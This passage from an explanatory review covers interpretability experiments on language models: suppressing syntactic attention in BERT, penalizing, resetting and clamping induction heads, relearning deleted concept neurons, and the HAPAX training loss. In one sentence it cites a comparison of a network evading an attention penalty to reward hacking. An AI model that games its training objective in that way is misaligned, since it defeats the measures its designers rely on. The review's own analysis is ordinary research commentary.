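where the sum runs over every word and its dependents, according to an automatic parser. A positive λ suppresses the structure, and they used 0.001. A negative λ promotes it. If the largest weight from "build" to "nests" in any head is 0.7 and the largest in the other direction is 0.5, then γ is 1.2 and the pair adds 0.0012 to the loss. That is very little, but a passage of 512 tokens contains hundreds of such pairs.

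Taking the maximum over the whole network makes it hard for a function to simply move to another head. If the subject head weakens and another head takes over its function, the new head has the largest weight and the penalty falls on it instead. The penalty worked in that the attachment score never made its usual jump. The score also stayed low on newspaper text not used in the penalty, so the suppression carried over to other text, unlike in the first attempt by Şahin and colleagues.

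The network could still have passed information between linked words in other ways. The penalty is the same whether one head gives a pair a weight of 0.2 or fifty heads do, so the network could have spread the connection thinly over many heads. It could also have passed information from "nests" to "build" through a third word that has no link to one of them. Neither would necessarily show up in the attachment score. So a low score shows that the recognizable structure is missing, but linked words may still exchange information.

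The penalty also discourages attention between a word and its parent when the attention is useful for reasons other than syntax. In English the two are often next to each other, and attending to "ugly" can help a model predict "nests" even if the model has learned nothing about adjectives.

### Broad performance recovers and grammar does not

For each setting, Chen and colleagues trained three models with different seeds and compared them after 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens, and again after 300,000. Some runs became numerically unstable after 300,000 steps. They evaluated the models on masked-word loss, BLiMP, and GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives averages and standard errors.

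| Model | Steps | Masked-word loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Suppressed | 100,000 | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| Promoted | 100,000 | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| Ordinary | 300,000 | 1.55 ± 0.00 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.05 |
| Suppressed | 300,000 | 1.76 ± 0.02 | 0.73 ± 0.00 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |
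| Promoted | 300,000 | 2.17 ± 0.04 | 0.63 ± 0.04 | 0.77 ± 0.01 |

On GLUE, the suppressed model's gap to the ordinary model shrank from 0.05 at the first checkpoint to 0.01 at the second, but on BLiMP it grew from 0.07 to 0.13. Guessing scores 0.5 on BLiMP, so the suppressed model ended with only about half of the ordinary model's advantage over chance. Its loss improved but stayed 0.21 higher than the ordinary model's, so it typically gave the hidden word about a fifth less probability.

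A rough comparison using the table suggests that slower learning alone doesn't explain the suppressed model's weakness in grammar. After 300,000 steps, it predicted words about as well as the ordinary model did after 100,000, with almost exactly the same loss and GLUE score, but it was worse at grammar, with a BLiMP accuracy of 0.62 instead of 0.74. If it were only learning more slowly, its BLiMP accuracy should have been about the same too.

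The size of the grammar deficit is uncertain. Each accuracy has a standard error of 0.05, so the difference of 0.13 after 300,000 steps has a standard error of about 0.07. Chen and colleagues found the smaller difference at 100,000 steps significant in a one-sided test. But the two comparisons use the same runs, so they do not independently confirm each other, and three seeds are few when accuracy varies this much between them.

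The suppressed model's recovery on GLUE has more than one possible explanation. In the ordinary model, most GLUE tasks improved abruptly at the structure onset, which would fit the explanation that they depended on syntactic attention and the suppressed model later compensated for its loss. But the training loss was also dropping quickly then, and almost anything the network was learning would have improved at the same time, so the tasks may never have needed the structure. GLUE also differs from BLiMP, which tests the model as it is, because researchers first fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of each GLUE task. Fine-tuning could repair some of the damage, especially if the penalty is no longer in force, and the GLUE score would then overstate what the suppressed model had learned on its own.

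Promoting syntactic attention by making λ negative had nearly the opposite effect. The model matched ordinary BERT on BLiMP but had a much higher loss and did far worse on GLUE. Syntactic attention beyond what BERT develops by itself evidently doesn't help in general, probably because heads that must attend to grammatical neighbors can't attend to other useful words.

### The alternative strategy

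The suppressed model's loss fell sharply around step 6,000, well before the structure onset in ordinary BERT, and for a while it was ahead of both the ordinary and the promoted model. Chen and colleagues concluded that it had found an "alternative strategy" that competes with syntactic attention and that ordinary BERT learns later or less well. They think this strategy relies on the meaning of words farther away in the text instead of the grammar of nearby ones.

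Their main evidence comes from a test in which they took a segment of n + 1 tokens from each of 1,000 documents, hid one token, and recorded the probability the model gave it. In the suppressed model, predictions improved first for the longest segments and then for progressively shorter ones. In ordinary BERT, they improved for all lengths at once, at the structure onset. The result is at least compatible with their account, because a model that treats its context as an unordered collection of words would benefit most from long segments, which contain more words.

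But it provides almost no evidence about long-range content, because the longest segments had only about ten tokens and the model reads 512 at a time. The contrast with ordinary BERT is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues saved checkpoints less often later in training, when the structure onset happens, and they acknowledge that this could make improvements in close succession look simultaneous.

In ordinary BERT, the nearest words get the largest attention weights, but in the suppressed model they do not. The penalty directly discourages attention to many of those words, so this pattern could be an effect of the penalty rather than a strategy that helps the network.

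The last piece of evidence concerns how concentrated the attention is, which they measured by its entropy:

H = −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the weight on word j. The entropy is zero if all the weight is on one word and highest if the weight is spread evenly. Chen and colleagues write that attention in the suppressed model has higher entropy, and conclude that it focuses on a few words. That conclusion requires lower entropy, which they report in the caption of the corresponding figure, so "higher" in the text is probably a slip. Even if attention is concentrated, that doesn't show what determines which words get the weight, and they note that attention weights are an unreliable guide to which words matter.

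The early drop in the loss is good evidence that the suppressed network learned another useful way to predict words in general, though what it learned is still mostly a guess. The BLiMP results suggest that this strategy is a poor substitute for syntactic attention where grammar decides the answer. The strategy may be at a particular disadvantage on BLiMP, which presents single short sentences. If it depends on surrounding content, it has little to work with in "These patients do respect themselves".

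### Lifting the penalty partway through

If the two strategies compete, a network might do best by learning the alternative first and syntactic attention afterward. Chen and colleagues tested this by setting λ to zero after a chosen number of steps and then training normally.

Suppression for the first 3,000 steps helped slightly. The structure onset came earlier and the attachment score jumped higher than in ordinary BERT. After 100,000 steps the loss was 1.75 instead of 1.77, and BLiMP accuracy was 0.75 instead of 0.74. Some of this gain may be luck, because Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 as the best of several release times using the same loss. By 300,000 steps the loss was 1.55 in both models and no significant difference in quality remained. Their predictions still differed more than those of two ordinary runs do, so the brief suppression had a lasting effect on the model.

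Lifting the penalty during the alternative transition, around step 6,000, gave the worst results. Models trained this way had the highest loss and the lowest GLUE and BLiMP scores, and they did worst in every BLiMP category except ellipsis (sentences that leave out a repeated word). Chen and colleagues suggest that a sudden change in the training objective does more harm while the network is reorganizing.

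After longer suppression, the attachment score no longer jumped once the penalty was removed. The pattern was the same when Chen and colleagues compared all models exactly 50,000 steps after removal, so a shorter time without the penalty does not explain it. A network that already relies on another strategy may have too little to gain from the usual one to develop it, at least within the length of these runs. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues write that the model learns the suppressed behavior "as soon as" training permits it, but their results support this only for brief suppression.

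These late-released models are hard to reconcile with the claim that grammar requires syntactic attention. Chen and colleagues describe the damage to them as limited, even though syntactic attention never emerged suddenly. It may have grown slowly to a sufficient level after the release. Alternatively, unrestricted attention may support much of grammar without specialized heads, and the continuously suppressed model may have done badly because the penalty was still restricting its attention.

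### Is the structure necessary?

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for learning grammar. But they also found that, across 25 public BERT models that differ only in their random seeds, those with higher attachment scores were no better at BLiMP or at predicting hidden words, which seems to contradict that conclusion.

The statistics they give for this are unusable. They report R² values of −2821 for the loss and −317 for BLiMP, but a squared correlation cannot be negative. Treating a model's loss or BLiMP accuracy as a direct prediction of its attachment score gives roughly these values, but that tests whether the two numbers are equal, not whether they are correlated. The finding therefore rests on their scatter plots, in which they see no relationship.

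Even if the correlation is truly zero, it is weak evidence about whether grammar requires syntactic attention, because all 25 models have it. Their attachment scores lie between about 0.38 and 0.46 and their BLiMP accuracies around 0.83 or 0.84, so there is very little variation to correlate. If grammar needs a certain amount of syntactic attention and doesn't benefit from more, all of these models may have enough. The promoted models support this idea, because their BLiMP accuracy started to climb while their attachment score was still rising. The missing correlation does count against the stronger claim that the more syntactic attention a model has, the better its grammar is.

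A more serious problem is that the penalty discouraged attention between grammatically linked words for any purpose, and those words are often neighbors. A model that can't easily attend to nearby words would probably do badly on BLiMP even if specialized heads had no importance of their own. Comparing models with equal loss doesn't remove this objection, since poor access to nearby words could hurt grammar more than it hurts the prediction of an average word. Chen and colleagues report no control that penalizes, by the same total amount, attention between words that are just as close but have no grammatical link. If such a control lowered BLiMP accuracy as much, the damage would have little to do with syntax.

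They do address the general worry that their penalty might affect some related factor. Their first answer is that the penalty targets syntactic links specifically, so whatever it changes should be syntactic attention or something closely associated with it. Here they concede part of the point, because easy access to neighboring words is also closely associated with syntactic attention. Their second answer is stronger. When they moved the structure onset earlier or later, the capabilities onset still came after it. The timing is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, although a common cause that the penalty also delays would produce the same order.

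They are also more careful in their conclusion than in their abstract, and allow that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these capabilities. An accuracy of 0.62 is still above chance, so the model partly compensated on grammar. The experiment supports the claim that BERT learns grammar considerably less well if training keeps discouraging attention between grammatically linked words. It is less clear whether BERT needs heads that specialize in particular links.

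### Later tests in other models

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) is the closest to a replication. It applied almost the same penalty to small GPT-2 models, which attend only to the current and earlier tokens. The models had two layers of eight heads each and were trained on 10 billion tokens. Without a penalty, the attachment score rose abruptly between 16 and 64 million tokens. With λ at 0.001 it rose briefly and then declined to nearly zero, and with λ at 0.01 it hardly rose. From the usual transition onward, the unpenalized model did best on BLiMP and the model with the stronger penalty did worst.

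So the loss of grammatical ability also occurs in models other than BERT, and it grows with the strength of the suppression. But a stronger penalty also restricts attention more to nearby words, so the new result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. Models with 16 heads may also be less able to compensate than BERT, which has 144.

Aoyama and Wilcox mainly wanted to know how well a model's predictions match the time people take to read each word. Ordinary models get worse at this after the transition. Most of the suppressed models also declined somewhat, but they generally ended up with a better match than the unpenalized model. Aoyama and Wilcox took the lack of correlation across the 25 BERT models as a sign that the strength of syntactic attention does not explain a model's eventual grammatical ability, though a minimum amount may still be necessary.

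Whether a finished model still uses its grammar-following heads is a separate matter, and the evidence on it is mixed. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. They used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which can continue with "blooming" if the model takes the flower as the subject, or with "made" if it takes the bed. Let P be the probability of "blooming" when the model has to choose between these two words. They defined the model's preference for the true subject as

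σ = (P in the full sentence − P with only "bed") / (P with only "flower" − P with only "bed")

A σ of 1 means the model behaves as if the flower were the only noun, and a σ of 0 means it behaves as if the bed were. In the intact model, σ averaged 0.94. When Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, σ fell to 0.72, so the model still mostly favored the true subject. This drop was not reliably larger than the drop from redirecting four randomly chosen heads. On a second measure, which compares the probabilities of all possible next words, the effect was larger than with the random heads.

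Timkey and Linzen offer two explanations. Information about the subject may also be available elsewhere in the network, which would be ordinary redundancy. Or the heads may have mattered earlier in training and since become vestigial, which would reconcile their result with the BERT experiment. They could not test the second explanation because OpenAI has not released checkpoints from GPT-2's training. They suggest repeating the experiment on the Pythia models, whose checkpoints are public.

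Some evidence suggests that such heads remain active in a finished Pythia model. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) multiplied the output of three heads in Pythia 1B by a factor greater than one. Accuracy rose, or stayed the same where it was already near its maximum, on BLiMP items about filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "what" belongs to a later empty position in the sentence. Strengthening these heads can therefore improve the model's grammar, but this doesn't show that the model would fail without them.

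## Penalizing or deleting parts that the task still rewards

The penalty on syntactic attention discouraged BERT from using one way of predicting words, but getting the grammar right still improved its predictions on the training text. The same conflict arises whenever researchers penalize, reset or delete part of a network without changing the training data. Training still favors the capability, so it tends to strengthen any remaining way of producing it. In experiments on induction heads and on neurons that respond to place names, this was usually enough to preserve the capability or bring it back.

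### A penalty on where heads attend

The copying model from the start of this article came from an attempt by Şahin and colleagues to prevent induction heads. They added this term to the ordinary loss:

penalty = (λ / LH) Σ score(l, h)

Here L is the number of layers, H is the number of heads per layer, and the sum runs over the prefix-matching scores of all heads. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

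The version computed on separate random sequences left copying in natural text intact, probably because random tokens don't resemble prose. The later version used positions in the training text where the same pair of tokens had occurred before, so copying would give the next token. Such positions made up 31.7% of the tokens in the data for the main 1-billion-parameter models, so a network that stopped copying would have a much higher loss. Şahin and colleagues report two values of λ that lowered the score, and with both the model still learned to repeat random sequences.

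The sequence "red cup nine sea red cup nine" shows what this penalty leaves alone.

| Current token | Correct next token | Position that the penalty covers | Neighboring position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" (5) | "cup" | 2, which holds "cup" | 3, which comes just after "cup" |
| "cup" (6) | "nine" | 3, which holds "nine" | 4, which comes just after "nine" |
| "nine" (7) | "sea" | 4, which holds "sea" | 5, which comes just after "sea" |

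The head that scored 0.8 in the earlier example would score zero if it moved all of its attention weight one place to the right. It could still copy correctly from the records at the neighboring positions, but each record would need to include the token from two places earlier. An early head that attends two places back could supply this information, and so could two previous-token heads in successive layers, each passing "red" along by one position.

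Moving the induction pattern to other heads, or splitting it among many, would not have reduced this penalty, because the formula adds up the attention of all heads. Spreading attention thinly could reduce the BERT penalty, so networks can get around the two formulas in different ways, and it is hard to write one that they can't get around. Şahin and colleagues compare the outcome to reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. They abandoned the attention penalty and instead removed the training reward for copying.

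### Resetting induction heads

They also tried destroying each induction head as it formed. In a model with 160 million parameters, they gave new random weights to any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. Training continued normally, but the model developed about three times as many induction heads as an ordinary one.

That count includes every head that scored above 0.25, a low threshold chosen because heads above 0.3 were due for a reset. Elsewhere, Şahin and colleagues count heads that score above 0.8. The resets also favored weak heads, as a head that stayed at 0.28 kept its weights while one that reached 0.35 lost them. Three times as many heads therefore need not mean three times as much copying, since many weak heads may have shared the work that a few strong ones normally do. The count also doesn't show how often a reset head grew back and how often another head took its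 place, and only the second would be relocation.

Regrowth makes sense because a reset removes an induction head but leaves the previous-token heads it depends on. In another experiment, Şahin and colleagues took the output of layer 4 from an ordinary model after 5,000 training steps, when that layer had previous-token heads, and inserted it into the same model with its original random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three heads that then scored highest were also among the top five in the finished model. Apparently, some heads have a slight tendency toward induction before any training, once earlier layers supply the right information, and training can amplify it.

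In a second version, Şahin and colleagues also reset the optimizer state for these heads. Optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of each weight's gradients and use them to set the size of the next update. With both the weights and these averages reset, training stalled and prefix-matching scores rose in every head. They describe the model as stuck trying to relearn induction heads, but they don't isolate the cause, and badly scaled updates may have contributed. Because the intervention disrupted training as a whole, this run gives little evidence about whether the network could copy without induction heads.

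### Leaving one head to learn the task

A head can grow back after being reset, but not while researchers hold it at zero. Singh and colleagues hold heads at zero with a method they call clamping, in which they overwrite chosen activations with their own values at every training step while the rest of the network learns as usual. They took the idea from optogenetics, a technique neuroscientists use to switch particular neurons on and off with light.

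The eight networks that each had a single working head in the second layer all learned the image-labeling task. The full network learns it in two stages. It first learns to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy, and stays on that plateau until induction heads form and the loss drops. With a single head, the drop came later. When Singh and colleagues left Head 3 and any one other head working, the loss followed almost the same course as in the full network. The additional heads therefore speed up learning but aren't necessary for it. Across five training seeds, heads that learned quickly alone also tended to become strong when all eight were available, although the relationship was fairly loose.

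Another test supports calling this relocation. In the full network, cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so the second layer supplies the answer. A lone second-layer head most likely does the matching and copying that the missing heads would have done.

An alternative mechanism for the task does exist, and Singh and colleagues found it with a different clamp. They fixed where one second-layer head attends and left the other seven free. They defined the head's induction strength as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. At a strength of 0, the clamped head attended equally to both labels, so it could not help distinguish them. Induction again relocated, as the network did not use the clamped head and formed induction heads elsewhere after the usual plateau.

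At a strength of −1, the clamped head attended only to the wrong label. The network now learned without a plateau, by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one. Suppose the labels are 2 and 4, and 2 is correct. Other heads add 1 to the logits of both, while the clamped head attends to the 4 and subtracts 1 from its logit, so the correct label ends up with a logit of 1 and the wrong one with 0. This solution depends on the clamped head even though that head has the lowest possible induction strength.

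This mechanism is unlikely to explain the single-head results. The clamp gave the network a perfectly reliable signal about the wrong answer, while an ordinary head would first have to learn that signal. Singh and colleagues sometimes saw such heads form on their own when there were two possible labels, but not when there were more. They suspect that imperfect versions of the subtraction work badly for some pairs of labels. The single-head networks had five labels. With one second-layer head, the first layer would also have to copy both labels to the output. Examining where each lone head attends would settle whether these networks use the mechanism.

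A replacement head must also work with the parts around it. Singh and colleagues froze the trained first layer of one network and trained a new second layer on top. The second layer learned much faster when both layers had started from the same seed than when they had started from different seeds. With different seeds, the frozen layer still supplied the necessary information, but in a different form that the new heads had to learn to use. The ease of relocation therefore depends on the form of the information in the residual stream as well as its presence.

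### Deleting the neurons for a concept

The single-head networks never had the missing heads. When parts are deleted from a trained network and training resumes, the rest of the network has already adapted to those parts. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this by deleting neurons that respond to place names. They used GPT-2, DistilGPT2 (a compact version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters) and DistilBERT (a compact version of BERT with 66 million). The paper gives GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but its results cover 12 layers, which fits the smallest version. They first fine-tuned each model for three epochs, or passes through the data, to label the names of people, places, organizations and other entities in news text.

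They ranked the neurons by how differently each responds to place names and to other tokens:

r = |average activation on place names − average activation on other tokens|

They then set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model on the same task. The table shows the F1 score for all types of names. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

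| Model | Neurons deleted | Before | After deletion | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Top half for place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2 | Top half for place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2 | Random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all its performance on the task when half its neurons were deleted, and regained most of it within two epochs. The model had originally needed only three epochs to learn the task, so it may have relearned the task rather than compensated for the deletion, using the general knowledge of language left in its remaining neurons. A fairer comparison would be to delete the same neurons before any fine-tuning and measure how long the model then takes to learn the task.

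DistilBERT's F1 fell by 94.9% on place names and by 96% across all types of names, so the deletion did not single out place names either. Losing half of all neurons is severe damage. In DistilGPT2, deleting a random half did much more harm than deleting the half chosen by the ranking, which suggests that the ranking did not find the neurons that mattered most. The randomly pruned model gained more in the first two epochs, 0.111 against 0.069, but took longer to return to its original score because it started lower. Lo and colleagues instead interpret its slower return as evidence that rapid recovery is specific to concept neurons. DistilGPT2 finished above its original score after both kinds of deletion, so part of its improvement probably came from extra training that would also have helped an undamaged model.

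To see where the concept returned, Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again and gave each a saliency between 0 and 1 based on its rank. They then calculated each layer's share of the neurons with a saliency above 0.5, adjusting for how many neurons remained in each layer. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share fell from 22.1% to 9.0%, while the share of layer 4, two layers earlier, rose from 13.5% to 20.1%. In GPT-2, the concept spread fairly evenly across the layers.

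The paper's figures for DistilGPT2 are inconsistent. In the concept-pruning experiment, the last layer has 25.8% of the salient neurons before deletion and 7.8% after retraining, but in the random-deletion experiment it has only 7.0% before deletion. The intact model may vary this much, or the paper may have swapped two columns. Either would make the apparent move to earlier layers uncertain, and DistilBERT provides clearer evidence.

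Lo and colleagues also asked whether the concept returned to neurons that already responded to something similar. For each neuron, they took the five tokens that activated it most before retraining and the five that did so afterward, then used word vectors to compare the average meaning of the two sets. In DistilBERT, neurons that became highly salient for the concept tended to have responded to similar words before. In DistilGPT2, most neurons scored high on similarity whether or not they had taken up the concept. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a firm link from these results.

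One DistilBERT neuron illustrates the difficulty. Its top tokens originally included "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining they included "Damascus" and "Venezuelan", and after eight they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". The neuron moved toward words about nationality and region and kept some of its old ones, but none of the final five names a place. Saliency also measures only how a neuron's activity differs between kinds of token, and a model may not use a neuron that responds to place names. Relocation plausibly describes DistilBERT's recovery, but confirming it would require ablating the neurons that now appear to represent the concept.

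### Recovery when the original parts remain

In a related experiment, the capability returned to its original place. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect-object sentences with wrong answers, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark" where Rebecca should receive them. Within five epochs, the margin in favor of the correct name fell from 3.55 to −11.06. Name-mover head 9.9 promoted the repeated name and suppressed the correct one. When they then fine-tuned the damaged model on correct sentences, it recovered the task with a circuit much like the original, in which head 9.9 again copied the correct name, more strongly than before. They found the same pattern for a task in which GPT-2 must give a number greater than an earlier one.

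This procedure, unlike a penalty or a deletion, changed the data so that training rewarded the wrong answer for a while. The heads remained, and a few epochs of fine-tuning had probably left most of what they had learned intact, so restoring them would take less change than building a replacement. Training could not restore what was deleted from DistilBERT, which may be why the concept turned up elsewhere.

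Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned an undamaged GPT-2 small on correct sentences. After three epochs, the direct contribution of backup head 10.10 had grown from 0.4 to 1.8, and the head behaved like an ordinary name-mover. This shows that training can turn a backup into a main component within a few epochs, as relocation in this circuit would require, although here the model had no damage to compensate for.

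Retraining does not always restore a pruned model's capabilities. *PASER* (2025), which presents a method for choosing data to retrain pruned language models, distinguishes capabilities whose supporting computation pruning has weakened from those whose pathways it has effectively removed. The weakened capabilities tend to respond well to retraining, while the others improve little, regardless of how much data the model receives or how good the data are. This fits the idea that retraining mostly strengthens what is left. But the distinction explains little unless researchers can identify a removed pathway before they see whether the capability returns.

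The effect of deletion also depends heavily on which parts are deleted. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), models specialized for one task collapsed after losing about 10% of their neurons when the most important were removed first, but declined only gradually when the least important were removed first. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, restored performance in pruned models, although the limited variety of the training data probably held back the recovery. By contrast, DistilGPT2 lost little performance when half of its neurons were removed. Evidently, ranking neurons by their response to a concept can miss the ones that performance depends on most, and a model that still does well after they are missed has had little to compensate for.

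### How a score can fall while the function remains

A structural score may capture only part of a function, even in a model where nothing has been suppressed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identified the five heads in each of several models with the strongest induction pattern on repeated random blocks of tokens. Ablating those five removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit that the model got from the repetition. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a larger group of 443 heads removed 97.1% of the benefit, while ablating 443 of the remaining heads removed 2.9%. Some heads in the larger group probably prepare information for others instead of copying, and redundancy may hide part of what the top five do. Still, a penalty that eliminated only those five heads could leave much of the copying mechanism in place.

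The score can also rise without the function depending more on the high-scoring heads. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on text mixed with short copying exercises, each made up of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. This reliably strengthened the induction pattern, but the models became no better overall at learning from examples in the prompt. Ablating the highest-scoring heads in each layer did the most relative damage to models trained on natural text alone, even though their induction pattern was weaker. The exercises seem to have produced more induction heads than the models needed, so losing the top ones mattered less.

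A simple comparison shows why a penalty can separate the score from the function. Let ℓ be the ordinary loss of a network that copies in the usual way, with a prefix-matching score of s. Suppose that copying by the next best route has a score near zero but raises the loss by c, and that not copying at all raises it by g. The totals that training tries to minimize are then:

| What the network does | Ordinary loss plus penalty |
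|---|---|
| Copies in the usual way | ℓ + λs |
| Copies by another route | ℓ + c |
| Does not copy | ℓ + g |

The other route is best if c is smaller than both λs and g. If λs is 0.10, c is 0.02 and g is 0.50, for example, the network does best by switching to that route, so the score falls to nearly zero but the copying remains. Increasing λ raises the total for the usual route but doesn't change the other two, so a stronger penalty of the same kind will not make the network stop copying.

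Training does not always find the best option, and the next best route can add a lot to the loss or be hard to learn. The suppressed BERT still had a higher loss than the ordinary model after training, so it had not found an equally good substitute for everything the penalty discouraged. Deleting a component works like an extremely large penalty on using it, and the outcome again depends on what the remaining components can do and how much relying on them adds to the loss. If c is small, researchers who want the network to stop copying have to change what training rewards so that copying lowers the loss by less, which reduces g.

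## Removing the reward for copying in language models

After their attention penalties failed, Şahin and colleagues tried HAPAX, a method that ignores the loss on every token an induction head could have predicted. It doesn't change the training text or the architecture. The name comes from hapax legomena, a linguistic term for words that occur only once in a text.

They wanted to know whether other forms of in-context learning depend on induction heads to develop. In-context learning means using the prompt to do a task better without changing the weights, and it often requires more than copying. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which does not appear in the prompt.

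### Which tokens count

HAPAX masks a token, meaning that it leaves the token out of the loss, if the same token has already followed the same preceding token in the passage. The set of masked positions is

M = { j : xᵢ₋₁ = xⱼ₋₁ and xᵢ = xⱼ for some earlier position i }

The loss is then the average over the set U of all remaining positions:

L = −(1/|U|) Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens), summed over t in U

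The model still reads the masked tokens and can attend to them, but training gives it no credit for predicting them. In the sentence "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", with one token per word, an induction head has something to copy at three positions.

| Token to predict | Preceding token | What followed that token earlier | Counts toward the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" (5) | "the" | "cat" | Yes |
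| "cat" (8) | "the" | "cat", "dog" | No |
| "ran" (9) | "cat" | "saw" | Yes |

HAPAX masks the loss on every token that matches an earlier continuation, so in any text, copying gives the wrong answer wherever the loss still counts. This removes the reward for copying and also rewards the model for making every earlier continuation less likely. A network that stopped copying would have a higher loss under the attention penalty but a lower one under HAPAX.

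The first token of a repeated passage still counts toward the training loss, because nothing before it indicates that a repetition is about to start. The model can therefore still learn that a name is likely to come up again, but not that the same words will follow it as before.

The rule also misses near-repetitions. For example, "National" with a space in front is a different token from "National" without one, but the ordinary model gives them similar embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). Their cosine similarity is 0.84, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. In a stricter version, Thresholded-HAPAX, an earlier pair only has to be similar for a token to be masked, with a cosine similarity above 0.3 for both tokens. At this threshold, a token matches about four others on average. The stricter rule masks 52.5% of the training tokens, compared with 31.7% for the exact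 rule.

Şahin and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on about 42 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, using the configuration of the Pythia models. Because HAPAX removes almost a third of the training signal, they also trained a control that masked the same number of positions at random, though only for 5,000 of the 19,900 steps. They repeated the main comparison with two other seeds and with models of 2.8 billion parameters. The runs with other seeds also used different hardware and a different numerical precision, so they test whether the overall pattern holds but can't isolate how much results vary by seed.

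### How far copying fell

To measure copying, Şahin and colleagues gave the models 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and checked whether the models predicted the 25th. At step 5,000, the HAPAX model was right 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 93.5% for the random-masking control. HAPAX therefore reduced copying because of which tokens it masked, not how many.

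Şahin and colleagues report that by the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at copying random tokens was 66% below the ordinary model's. The gap had been 86% at step 5,000, so the HAPAX model probably regained some of this ability, even though training discouraged copying in real text. Near-repetitions may have helped, since the thresholded model, which could not benefit from them, ended 89% below the ordinary model.

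A model could also solve the test without induction. The missing token is the only one that has appeared just once, so the model could find it by ruling out the other 24, much as GPT-2 rules out the repeated name in the sentences about Mary and John. Stopping the repetition halfway and having the model predict the next token would remove this shortcut. On repeated Wikipedia passages, where HAPAX training should matter more, copying declined as training went on.

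The attention heads also changed. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point, compared with one in the HAPAX model. With the other two seeds, the counts were 8 and 9 in the ordinary models and 1 and 2 in the HAPAX models. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model made the token they attended to less likely, which is the opposite of the usual effect. In the ordinary model, two of the top ten did so. The new loss rewards this behavior because a head that finds the earlier continuation can help the model avoid it. The score therefore overstates how much the heads copy in this case, whereas it understated copying under the attention penalty.

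### The sudden improvement in using context

Much of the evidence that induction heads are the basis of in-context learning comes from measuring how well a model uses a long passage. Şahin and colleagues measured this by the token-loss difference, the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. Olsson and colleagues had found that models improve abruptly on this kind of measure just as their induction heads form.

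In the runs with extra seeds, the difference for the ordinary models jumped in the same way, reaching 0.45 at step 1,600. The difference for the HAPAX models stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then became negative, so they predicted late tokens worse than early ones. A long passage contains more repeated pairs, which these models had learned to avoid, so this result is weak evidence about their other uses of context.

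Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using only tokens that exact copying could not predict. On these tokens, the ordinary model improved gradually and did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model. The sudden improvement seems to have been mostly the onset of copying, so its timing is weak evidence that induction heads produce other kinds of in-context learning.

### Tasks whose answer is not in the prompt

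The main test consisted of 34 tasks in which, as in the one about Cairo, the answer is not part of the query. Şahin and colleagues call these abstractive tasks. Each prompt gave five examples before the query. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. The researchers therefore ran a second test that kept the right answer out of the examples. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

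| Type of task (number) | Ordinary | HAPAX | Thresholded | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out | Thresholded, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and capitalization (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 15.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 | 19.1 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 18.3 | 30.3 | 39.9 | 18.3 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
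| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 | 1.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 10.9 | 15.1 | 22.1 | 12.8 |

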